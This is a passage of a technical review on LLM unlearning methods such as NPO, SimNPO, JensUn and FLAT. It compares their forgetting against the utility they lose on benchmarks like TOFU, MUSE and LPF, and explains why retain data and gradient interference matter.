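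The retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. On the 10 percent split, NPO with cross-entropy on retain answers was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 (NPO alone) to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and had fallen by a weight of 5.

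The rise in forget quality surprised them, because the retain loss is supposed to work against forgetting. They conjecture that it preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model answers as the retrained model would, with a fluent sentence that contains the wrong name. Forget quality increases with that kind of resemblance, so the result doesn't show that retain data makes the old facts harder to recover.

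Every success on larger forget sets used a retain loss. NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss was the only method whose forget quality passed 0.05 when forgetting 20 or 30 percent of TOFU. At 50 percent, it reached only about 0.001 with the standard weights, but raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90 percent. These larger splits also make retaining easier. Forgetting half of TOFU leaves 2,000 questions to forget and 2,000 to keep. If training draws one retain question per forget question, as TOFU's baselines do, it can cover most of the retained material in a few epochs, compared with about a quarter on the 5 percent split.

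The main comparison reports each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. A developer couldn't choose the stopping point that way, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model. The stopping point matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after a few epochs and stayed there.

Two methods are also hard to rank when one forgets more and the other preserves more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that gradient ascent did better on forgetting and NPO on retention. To compare them fairly, they averaged each unlearned model's parameters with the original's, adjusting the proportions until both models preserved retained answers equally well. They then measured how much of an answer it was meant to forget each model could complete from the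 opening words. By this measure, NPO forgot more. But careful tuning considerably improved variants of gradient ascent, so part of NPO's lead in other papers may come from poorly tuned baselines.

### The objection of reference model bias

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the frozen model is a poor reference, a problem they call reference model bias. At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the frozen one, so $r$ is 1 and the weight is 1 for every example, regardless of its length or how well the model had memorised it. The weights stay close to 1 during the first epoch, when NPO behaves much like gradient ascent and can already greatly reduce utility.

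Later in training the weights differ, but not always in a helpful way. Suppose the frozen model had memorised one answer, with a log probability of −2, and had barely learned another of the same length, with −30. Unlearning then brings both to −40. The first has fallen by 38 and gets a weight of 0.04, while the second has fallen by only 10 and gets a weight of 0.54. The model is now equally unlikely to give either answer, yet NPO gives about 12 times as much weight to the one the frozen model had barely learned.

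Fan and colleagues tested this by splitting TOFU's 5 percent forget set in half and training the original model on only one half. They then unlearned both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the unseen half. This contrast is extreme, since an ordinary forget set contains only examples from the training data.

Length has a similar effect. NPO unlearns longer answers faster because they have more tokens, whose gradients add up, and its weight on these answers also fades sooner. If every token has dropped to 37 percent of its original probability, the weight is 0.54 for a 10-token answer and 0.013 for a 50-token one. On the original 5 percent split, NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. This is weaker evidence than the memorisation test, because both scores are far above 0.05 and each half contains only 100 questions.

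### SimNPO

SimNPO, the alternative that Fan and colleagues propose, leaves out the frozen model and divides the answer's log probability by its length:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

γ is an optional margin that makes the forgetting stricter. In their tests a positive margin reduced utility, so they normally set it to zero. Let $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the typical probability of a token in the answer. The weight on the gradient is then

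$$W'=\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

The first factor shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely in absolute terms, and the second stops long answers from counting for more than short ones. With β = 2.5 and a 10-token answer, the weight is 0.087 when the typical token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.0006 when it has a probability of 0.1. An answer that was unlikely before unlearning therefore gets a small weight from the start.

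SimNPO is also flawed because it pushes hardest against likely answers, whether their probability comes from memorised facts or from ordinary language. Even a retrained model would assign fairly high probability to some forget answers, for example when the question reveals most of the wording. The frozen model's probability can't separate memorised facts from ordinary language either, but it at least shows how likely each answer was before unlearning.

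The results favour SimNPO over NPO on nearly every measure, by margins that vary a lot:

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5 percent, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5 percent, utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10 percent, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU 10 percent, utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE news, questions on forgotten text | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
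| MUSE news, questions on retained text | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE books, questions on retained text | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| WMDP, biology accuracy | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| WMDP, MMLU accuracy | 59% | 44% | 48% |

On the 10 percent split, SimNPO's utility equals the original model's, even though its performance on the remaining invented authors dropped. ROUGE on these authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54, and the probability of correct answers about them fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Higher probabilities and truth ratios on real authors and world facts offset these drops in the harmonic mean. NPO lowered the same two scores further, to 0.44 and 0.46.

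On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model scored 33.3 on questions about the forgotten text, so NPO had closed only a fifth of the gap between the original model and this ideal, yet it lost about 17 points on the retained text. On WMDP, both methods lowered biology accuracy below RMU's 32 percent but did more damage to general knowledge, measured by MMLU, where RMU kept 57 percent accuracy. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's better retention to the fact that it updates only three layers. They acknowledge that SimNPO still works by driving the model away from its trained state, which inevitably reduces utility somewhat.

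SimNPO's own loss uses no retain data, but Fan and colleagues added a retain loss in these tests. On TOFU, they searched for the retain loss's weight, λ, between 0.05 and 0.25 for SimNPO and between 0.5 and 1.5 for NPO. SimNPO divides its forget loss by the length of the answer, which makes the forget gradient smaller, so a smaller λ can give a similar balance between the two losses and doesn't mean that SimNPO needs less protection.

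### What the yardstick leaves unprotected

Both losses depend only on the forget answers. If two models assign the same low probability to each forget answer, NPO gives them the same loss, even if one still answers other questions correctly and the other produces gibberish. Smaller updates usually do less damage, but neither loss specifies which other answers the model should keep.

The probability taken from the old answer also tends to go to alternatives that the model already favours. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shift has a consistent direction. They used NPO to unlearn 5 percent of TOFU's authors from two small Llama 3.2 models, collected the final models' answers, and checked whether earlier updates had moved the models towards those answers. The updates had done so at every checkpoint,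 so NPO was moving the models towards a stable outcome that nobody had chosen. That outcome isn't necessarily a sensible answer. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 2 sometimes repeated itself after NPO or inserted stray German words into English replies, and that models unlearned with NPO and with SimNPO both answered one question about an author's style by repeating the word "running".

Utility can also keep falling after forgetting has levelled off. *IMU* (2025) reports a run in which NPO quickly brought accuracy on the forget set down to about 2.4 percent, where it stayed, while utility kept falling from 92.0 to 85.9 percent. This can happen even though NPO's gradient weight shrinks, because small updates in the same direction add up and the forget loss does nothing to reverse their side effects.

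This is why researchers often add a retain loss to NPO. Zhang and colleagues needed one for their best results on large forget sets, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still pairs NPO with separate retain updates. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* concludes that none of the forget losses it examined preserved overall performance by itself, and that adding KL divergence on retain data is promising.

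Wang and colleagues, in the paper that introduces the forget-only method FLAT, list NPO as needing a frozen model but no retain data. This is correct for NPO's loss, but many published NPO results also used retain data. The table below therefore separates what each method's loss needs from what researchers commonly add.

| Method | Needs retain data | Needs a frozen model | Common addition |
|---|---|---|---|
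| Gradient ascent | No | No | A retain loss, which makes it gradient difference or KL minimisation |
| Gradient difference | Yes | No | None |
| KL minimisation | Yes | Yes | None |
| Preference optimisation (template answers) | Yes | No | None |
| LLMU | Yes | Yes | None |
| RMU | Yes | Yes | None |
| DPO with a template answer | No | Yes | Retain loss |
| NPO | No | Yes | Retain loss |
| SimNPO | No | No | Retain loss |
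| FLAT | No | No | None |

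## How much utility is lost in tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests use more recent models and, in some cases, facts the models learned in their original training. Methods that forget thoroughly still tend to damage other answers, but the damage ranges from a few points to complete collapse. Much of this variation comes from the training settings and how researchers measure utility.

### JensUn

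Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduce JensUn, which trains a model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on retain data. Both losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The formula compares each distribution with the average of the two, so their order doesn't matter and the result never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. For the two distributions in the earlier KL example, the JSD is about 0.022, roughly a quarter of the KL divergence. The full objective is

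$$L=\lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y'_{<t})\,\|\,\delta_{y'_t}\big)\Big]+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y'$ is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the old answer, and $\delta_{y'_t}$ is the distribution that assigns probability 1 to token $t$ of $y'$. The second term requires both retain data and the frozen original model.

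Singh and colleagues chose JSD because its forget and retain gradients both start near zero and grow together. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The forget gradient with respect to the model's raw scores has a total size of $2(1-q)$ with KL divergence and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JSD. If $q$ is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain gradient starts at zero in both cases, so with KL divergence the large forget gradient changes the model before the retain loss has any effect.

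In their runs, the KL version's reply quality dropped early and never recovered. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small step. The balance between the two losses probably matters more than the size of either one.

### JensUn compared with older methods

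Singh and colleagues wrote a dataset called LPF (Less Prominent Facts) to test unlearning on knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. Its 100 forget questions cover five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Another 400 questions about related events serve as retain data for training, and 100 more, about events that don't appear in training, test what the model has kept.

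A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both when they are asked alone and when they follow three retain questions with their answers. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each answer is correct. Measured accuracy on forget questions was up to 43 points higher with this test than when each question is asked once.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B are below. Every method except gradient ascent also used a retain loss.

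| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Win rate | Repetition score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 | 637 | 59.6 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 625 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 54.3 | 0.42 | 628 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 0.37 | 618 | 49.6 |
| KL version of JensUn | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 | 600 | 58.1 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 | 447 | 57.6 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 442 | 57.5 |
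| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 0.10 | 101 | 57.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 23.4 |

NPO removed most of the forget answers but lowered the model's score on retain questions by 15.3 points. RMU kept nearly all the retained answers, but its forget accuracy never fell below 12.0 percent at the five learning rates tested, and its MMLU accuracy dropped by 10 points. At the lowest rate, MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.6 percent, but forget accuracy was 35.0 percent.

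JensUn has the best overall result in the table. With only 100 forget questions, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. The win rates come from 300 prompts and have a standard error of up to 0.03, so 0.48 is indistinguishable from 0.50.

JensUn's advantage held on two other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, JensUn lowered retain accuracy from 80.6 to 72.7 percent, while RMU lowered it to 32.3 percent and still left forget accuracy at 18.0 percent. RMU's good retention on the 3B model therefore doesn't carry over to every model. The section "When the same knowledge belongs to both sets" covers SUITE and a later variant, JensUn++.

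### Damage that MMLU misses

MMLU is multiple-choice, and the usual scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can score well without writing a sentence. Singh and colleagues therefore added two measures based on free-form replies to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the unlearned model's reply scores higher than the original model's, with ties counting as half. A language model scores the replies from 1 to 10. If the unlearned model wins 100 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 140, its win rate is (100 + 30) / 300 = 0.43. A model whose utility is perfectly preserved should have a win rate of about 0.5.

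The repetition score measures how varied the two- and three-token sequences are in the replies. A higher score is better, and a model that keeps repeating one word scores close to zero.

MMLU accuracy alone misses some of the lost utility. SimNPO's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but its repetition score fell from 637 to 101 and it won only a tenth of the comparisons. The KL version of JensUn had nearly normal MMLU and repetition scores but a win rate of 0.36, so its replies had become worse in ways the other two measures didn't detect.

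But a model can keep a good win rate and still lose specific facts. On RWKU, Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove knowledge of 10 famous people from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). Accuracy on direct questions about these people fell from 78.6 to 6.1 percent. The win rate was 0.52 and MMLU accuracy barely moved, from 63.4 to 63.2 percent, but accuracy on direct questions about neighbouring facts fell from 60.8 to 42.4 percent.

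JensUn loses 18.4 points on RWKU, compared with 4.1 on LPF. Singh and colleagues attribute the larger loss on RWKU to a complete mismatch between the retain data used for training and for testing. The training data was text about 10 other people, while the test asked about facts close to the forgotten ones. On LPF, both sets contained the same kind of question about closely related events. JensUn's small loss on LPF may therefore depend on having retain data that closely matches the test.

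The model also gave the template answer to some questions on retained topics. On paraphrases of LPF's retain training questions, 4.2 percent of replies were refusals or broken repetitions of the refusal. The rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

### What the retain coefficient changes

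Singh and colleagues also varied λ_R, the weight of the retain loss, for four methods. These runs used 60 epochs and no paraphrased training questions, and the retain accuracy below comes from the 400 questions used in training, so the numbers are not comparable with the table above.

| Method | λ_R | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on retain training questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 76.0 | 52.6 | 0.50 |
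| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 0.21 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.98 | 67.0 | 84.4 | 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 19.0 | 51.8 | 0.38 |
| RMU | 1.2 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 0.44 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 2 | 2.0 | 48.8 | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 5 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 0.52 |

For JensUn, weights from 0.5 to 2 gave almost the same result, but forget accuracy rose sharply to 38.0 percent at a weight of 3. Raising the weight further preserved hardly any additional retained answers. A developer who picked 3 instead of 2 would conclude that the method barely works.

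Accuracy on the retain questions used in training overstates how much knowledge gradient difference preserves. The method's retain loss trains on the correct answers, so the model learns answers it didn't know before. With a weight of 0.5, accuracy on the training questions rose from 52.6 to 58.9 percent, while the same model's accuracy on the 100 held-out retain questions fell from 60.1 to 48.8 percent. JensUn can't raise accuracy in this way, because its retain loss only trains the model to reproduce the original model's predictions.

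The training recipe mattered even more for NPO. Ten epochs with five paraphrases of each question left its held-out retain accuracy at 44.8 percent, but 60 epochs without paraphrases, which is about the same amount of training, left it at 14.1 percent. The loss of accuracy was three times as large, although the method, model and facts were the same. The sweep also left out NPO, which was tested only with a retain weight of 1. In the 2024 tests on TOFU, NPO's utility kept rising as the retain weight increased to 5, so more tuning might have improved its results here.

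### TOFU on newer models, and in LLM agents

TOFU's 2024 baselines ran on Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B. This is the first step of a study of LLM agents, which combine a language model with stored memory and tools such as web search.

They unlearned 5 percent of the authors and scored answers with token-level F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 on forget questions and 50.2 on retain questions, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4. The last column of the table divides the points lost on retain questions by the points lost on forget questions, so a value of 1 means the method damaged both equally.

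| Model and method | Retain loss | Epochs | Change on forget questions | Change on retain questions | Retain points lost per forget point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | Cross-entropy | 5 | −6.3 | −1.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama, KL minimisation | KL divergence | 5 | −2.0 | +0.3 | None lost |
| Llama, NPO | None | 10 | −22.9 | −15.8 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | Cross-entropy | 5 | −22.7 | −11.3 | 0.50 |
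| Qwen, KL minimisation | KL divergence | 5 | −26.8 | −24.3 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, NPO | None | 10 | −21.7 | −18.7 | 0.86 |

NPO seems by far the most damaging method on Llama, but Lin and colleagues define it without a retain loss and trained it for twice as many epochs as the other two methods. It also forgot much more. The result shows how much utility NPO loses without retain data under these settings, but not whether NPO with a retain loss would do more damage than gradient difference.

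Llama avoided damage under KL minimisation mainly because it forgot very little. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, Qwen lost 24.3 points on the retain questions, nearly as much as on the forget questions, so the best method for one model can be the worst for another.

Word overlap is also a crude measure. Even a model that had never seen the authors would score above zero. Scores for a retrained model would show how far above, but Lin and colleagues don't report any.

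Giving the unlearned models a search tool lowered their average score across both models and all three methods, from 34.9 to 17.3 on retain questions and from 29.7 to 12.9 on forget questions. Qwen's reply was empty on 24 to 58 percent of questions, depending on the method and question set. But Lin and colleagues tested the original models only without tools, so we can't tell how much of this drop unlearning caused.

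Stored memory had the opposite effect on retain questions, raising the average to 56.8, which is higher than either original model scored without memory. An agent can therefore score well overall even when the model inside it is damaged.

### Collapse during training on MUSE

Utility losses are larger on MUSE's long texts. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tracked the score on retain questions while a model unlearned the Harry Potter books. With gradient ascent, the score fell close to zero after enough updates. The same happened with a variant of NPO designed to withstand later fine-tuning, even though NPO's forget loss pushes the model less as forgetting proceeds.

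They then compared the methods, using the checkpoint they judged best for each. This was after one epoch on the books and after 6 or 10 epochs on the news articles. In each cell, the first score is for questions about the forgotten text and the second is for questions about the retained text.

| Method | Books: forgotten / retained | News: forgotten / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.9 / 69.4 | 63.9 / 55.4 |
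| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 / 0.2 | 32.7 / 10.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 / 31.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.0 / 30.3 | 48.1 / 40.1 |

On the news articles, adding a cross-entropy retain loss to NPO raised the retain score from 0.0 to 40.1, but it also raised the score on the forgotten text from 0.0 to 48.1. The retrained model scored about 33 on the forgotten text in earlier tests, so NPO removed too much on its own and too little with the retain loss. On the books, the retain loss made almost no difference. The best result there was 49.6, 20 points below the original, from a method described in "Changing the update so that forgetting does less damage".

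One possible reason is that training on the books stopped so early. In JensUn's run on LPF, accuracy on retain questions dropped during the first 50 updates. Forget accuracy reached zero by update 100, but retain accuracy didn't return to its original level until around update 175. Stopping as soon as forgetting was complete would have made JensUn look more damaging. With gradient ascent, stopping later does more damage, so no single stopping point suits every method.

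Unlearning had not completely erased the retained knowledge. When Yan and colleagues trained the NPO model for 100 steps on samples of the forgotten books, its score on retained text rose from 31.3 to 61.3. Much of the lost utility was therefore knowledge that the model still held but could no longer produce. Similarly, a low forget score does not necessarily mean that the forgotten knowledge is gone.

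### Fine-tuned knowledge may be cheaper to remove

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, is easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training. They study multimodal models, which take images as well as text, but their argument applies to any model.

Suppose fine-tuning changed the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which never contained the added facts, so no utility is lost relative to $\theta_0$.

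No such earlier model exists for knowledge from original training. Let γ be how far the score on the unwanted knowledge must fall for unlearning to count as successful. Chew and colleagues assume that, near the original parameters:

- moving the parameters by a distance $d$ lowers this score by at most $Kd$;
- the score on other knowledge can initially rise by at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance, because the model is already near its best;
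- every move of distance $d$ leaves the other knowledge at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what that initial slope predicts;
- $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\mu\gamma/2K$.

The first assumption means that successful forgetting requires a move of at least γ/$K$. The others then give a minimum cost to the other knowledge:

$$\text{cost}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\;>\;0$$

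With γ = 2, $K$ = 4, μ = 8 and $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.5, the parameters must move by at least 0.5. This move lowers utility by at least 1.0 and can recover at most 0.25, so the net loss is at least 0.75.

The proof depends mainly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. Under this assumption, every direction of change harms other knowledge, so no update can remove one fact and leave the rest alone. But a model with billions of parameters may well have directions that hardly affect its other answers. The proof also shows only that the loss of utility is above zero, and on LPF, where the knowledge came from original training, JensUn lost just 4.1 points.

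The result that fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without losing utility shows that a solution exists, but not that an unlearning method will find it. A developer who still had $\theta_0$ wouldn't need an unlearning method. The result also doesn't fit TOFU's retain questions well, because the same fine-tuning teaches the model about both the authors to forget and the authors to keep, and going back to $\theta_0$ would erase both. The argument applies only to the parts of TOFU's utility score that cover real authors and world facts.

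Chew and colleagues also compared the two kinds of knowledge directly, using real and invented faces and landmarks. With NPO under identical settings, scores on invented items collapsed within the first epoch, while scores on real items fell much more slowly. They saw this on two models, although the gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods. The experiment measures how fast knowledge disappears rather than how much utility is lost at the same level of forgetting.

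Benchmarks built on invented facts can make forgetting look easier than it would be in practice. They are still useful for comparing the model a method produces with a retrained model. A method that does badly on them has failed at what should be the easier task, but a good score is only weak evidence that the method can remove knowledge a model learned in its original training with a similar loss of utility.

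### Comparing methods fairly

A method that forgets less will usually preserve more, so retain scores mean little unless the methods have forgotten equally. In the LPF sweep, gradient difference and JensUn both reached a forget accuracy of zero with λ_R at 0.5, so their win rates at that setting, 0.21 and 0.48, are a fair comparison of reply quality. The scores of gradient difference and NPO on Llama in the agent study cannot be compared this way, because one method lost 6.3 points on forget questions and the other lost 22.9.

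If methods can't reach the same level of forgetting, researchers can vary a setting such as λ_R and plot forgetting against utility for each method. One method is clearly better if it keeps more utility at every level of forgetting. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much forgetting the developer needs.

Each method also needs its own tuning. Chew and colleagues compared KL minimisation with RMU on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model. RMU won clearly when both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin when both used 0.00005. They then tuned nine methods separately, choosing each method's settings by scores on training examples and testing on different examples of the same concepts. Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B.

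Even that ranking depends on whether the score counts gains over the original model. Chew and colleagues ranked methods by the average retain score minus the average forget score. On LLaVA, gradient difference lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images from 72.3 to 48.5 percent. The model's average retain score still rose from 56.8 to 62.6, because training on retain answers improved fill-in-the-blank and free-form replies. Capping each retain score at the original model's would give an average of 51.0, a loss of 5.8 points.

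Finally, a fair comparison requires methods to have access to the same data. On both models that Chew and colleagues tested, NPO ranked last and gradient ascent second to last. Their descriptions of these two methods mention no retain data, while gradient difference trained on it directly, so the ranking partly reflects the value of having retain data.

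## Why similar answers blur what is forgotten and what is kept

Retain data usually reduces the loss of utility. However, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the forget-only method FLAT, argue in their abstract that training on retain data, or on a frozen model's implicit knowledge of it, "tends to blur the boundaries" between forgotten and retained data, because different questions often get similar responses. In their introduction, they write only that it "may" do so.

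Different questions often have similar answers. Every date of birth, for example, consists of a day, a month and a year. But this similarity alone doesn't show that retain data makes the resulting damage worse.

### How forgetting one answer changes another

With $F$ again standing for the forget loss, let $\ell_r$ be the loss on a single retain example. A forget step of size η moves the parameters from θ to $\theta-\eta\nabla F(\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on the retain example changes by

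$$\ell_r(\theta-\eta\nabla F)-\ell_r(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\langle\nabla F(\theta),\nabla \ell_r(\theta)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. When the inner product is negative, the forget step raises the loss on the retain example. Gradient ascent uses $F=-\ell_f$, where $\ell_f$ is the prediction loss on the forget example, so the change in the retain loss becomes $+\eta\langle\nabla\ell_f,\nabla\ell_r\rangle$. Gradient ascent so damages a retain answer when the prediction losses on the retain and forget answers have similar gradients.

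Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the prediction loss are (3, 1) for the forget example and (2, −1) for the retain example. Their inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, so an unlearning step with η = 0.01 raises the loss on the retain example by about 0.05. For a retain example with the gradient (−1, 3), the inner product is zero and the loss hardly changes. This approximation shows which retain examples are at risk, although it gets worse over many steps, and optimisers such as AdamW change the direction of the step.

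Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, give the example of "When was J. K. Rowling born?" as a forget question and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" as a retain question. The answers are July 31, 1965 and July 18, 1918. The model's last layer shows most clearly why their gradients align. This layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $V$ to give every possible next token a score. For one token from each answer,

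$$\langle\nabla_V\ell_f,\nabla_V\ell_r\rangle=(e_f\cdot e_r)\,(h_f\cdot h_r)$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. The inner product is large when the activations are similar and so are the errors.

The two questions differ only in the name, so their activations just before the answer are probably similar. Both answers begin with "July". If the model gives "July" a probability of 0.9 after each question, its error on that token is −0.1 in both cases, which contributes 0.01 to $e_f\cdot e_r$. Once unlearning has lowered the probability for Rowling to 0.1, her error is −0.9 and the contribution is 0.09. Unlearning Rowling's answer can therefore affect Mandela's more strongly as forgetting proceeds.

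The two answers differ in the day of the month. Making "31" less likely for Rowling moves probability to other numbers, which may include Mandela's "18", so the last layer gives no clear reason to expect damage to Mandela's day. In earlier layers, however, the two questions may share the computation that leads from a name to a date. A question such as "On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?" is also about a writer, but its wording and answer format differ, so its gradient probably overlaps less with that of the Rowling question.

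### Damage from forgetting and interference from retain data

Adding a retain loss $R$ with weight λ changes both losses:

$$\Delta F\approx-\eta\big(\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2+\lambda\langle\nabla F,\nabla R\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta R\approx-\eta\big(\langle\nabla F,\nabla R\rangle+\lambda\lVert\nabla R\rVert^2\big)$$

In the example with two parameters, gradient ascent gives $\nabla F=(-3,-1)$, and $\nabla R=(2,-1)$. With η = 0.01 and no retain data, the forget loss falls by 0.10 and the retain loss rises by 0.05. Adding the retain data with λ = 1 keeps the retain loss unchanged but halves the progress in forgetting, because the forget loss falls by only 0.05.

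The forget loss damages similar answers whether or not the developer uses retain data, and retain data may repair that damage. FLAT's claim concerns the reverse effect, where retain data interferes with forgetting. For example, training the model on Mandela's birth date also makes "July" more likely as an answer about Rowling. This slows forgetting, but a few more training steps can make up for that, so it doesn't by itself blur the boundary between what is forgotten and what is kept. Supporting the claim would require showing that a model trained with retain data keeps less of the retained knowledge than one trained without it, when both have forgotten equally.

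The claim is also hard to apply to every method that uses a frozen model. Minimizing KL divergence on retain data pulls the model back towards its old predictions, but NPO uses the frozen model only to scale the forget step, so it transfers no knowledge of the retain answers.

A test of repeated unlearning even suggests that a good frozen model helps. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues removed 1 percent of TOFU's authors at a time. NPO's utility fell to zero within a few rounds when each round used the previous round's unlearned model as its frozen copy. Utility remained stable when they used the original model as the frozen copy throughout. They note that this has a privacy drawback, because the developer has to keep a model that still contains the data people asked to have removed.

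### What FLAT's experiments show about the claim

None of Wang and colleagues' experiments isolates blurring as the cause of lost utility, and most compare methods that also differ in their forget losses. The closest test adds a retain loss to FLAT, which on its own trains the model away from the old answer and towards a template answer. On TOFU's 5 percent split, the retain loss raised utility from 0.02 to 0.49 and forget quality from 0.02 to 0.15. On the 10 percent split, it raised utility from 0.16 to 0.52 and forget quality from 0.001 to 0.077.

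Retain data therefore improved both scores, the opposite of what the claim predicts. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that retain data doesn't significantly blur the boundary on TOFU, which they attribute to its separable author profiles. They say they are mainly interested in unlearning copyrighted text, where a developer often has only the text to be forgotten. But TOFU asks similar questions about every author, so if similar responses were enough to make retain data harmful, the harm should have appeared there.

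They also replaced FLAT's template answers with retain data while unlearning a Harry Potter book from Llama 2 7B. They measured how closely the model's continuations matched the book with BLEU, a score for shared word sequences. The model scored 0.24 with retain data and 0.68 with template answers. The ideal was 0.49, the score of the model that had never been fine-tuned on the books, so the model forgot more than the ideal with retain data. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 55.9 percent with retain data and 55.7 percent with templates. This test can't isolate the effect of retain data either, because it removes the templates at the same time.

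### Questions with similar wording

Chang and Lee tested which retain questions suffer most when a model forgets people. They asked Llama 3 8B to forget 150 answers about 10 public figures, and measured the damage on three neighbour sets:

- 182 questions about linked people, whose Wikipedia pages and the target's link to each other, such as Emma Watson for J. K. Rowling;
- 150 questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain;
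- 212 questions with similar wording, such as the one about Mandela's birth.

To compare wording, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one question into the other, which is the Levenshtein distance. The similarity of two masked questions $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

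$$1-\frac{\text{distance}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(\text{length}(s_1),\text{length}(s_2))}$$

Questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 count as similarly worded, and those at 0.4 or below count as differently worded. Questions about linked people and people in the same profession had to be worded differently from the forget questions. To build the similarly worded set, Chang and Lee looked for groups of at least three similar forget questions and put new names into each group's shared pattern. They kept only questions the model could already answer.

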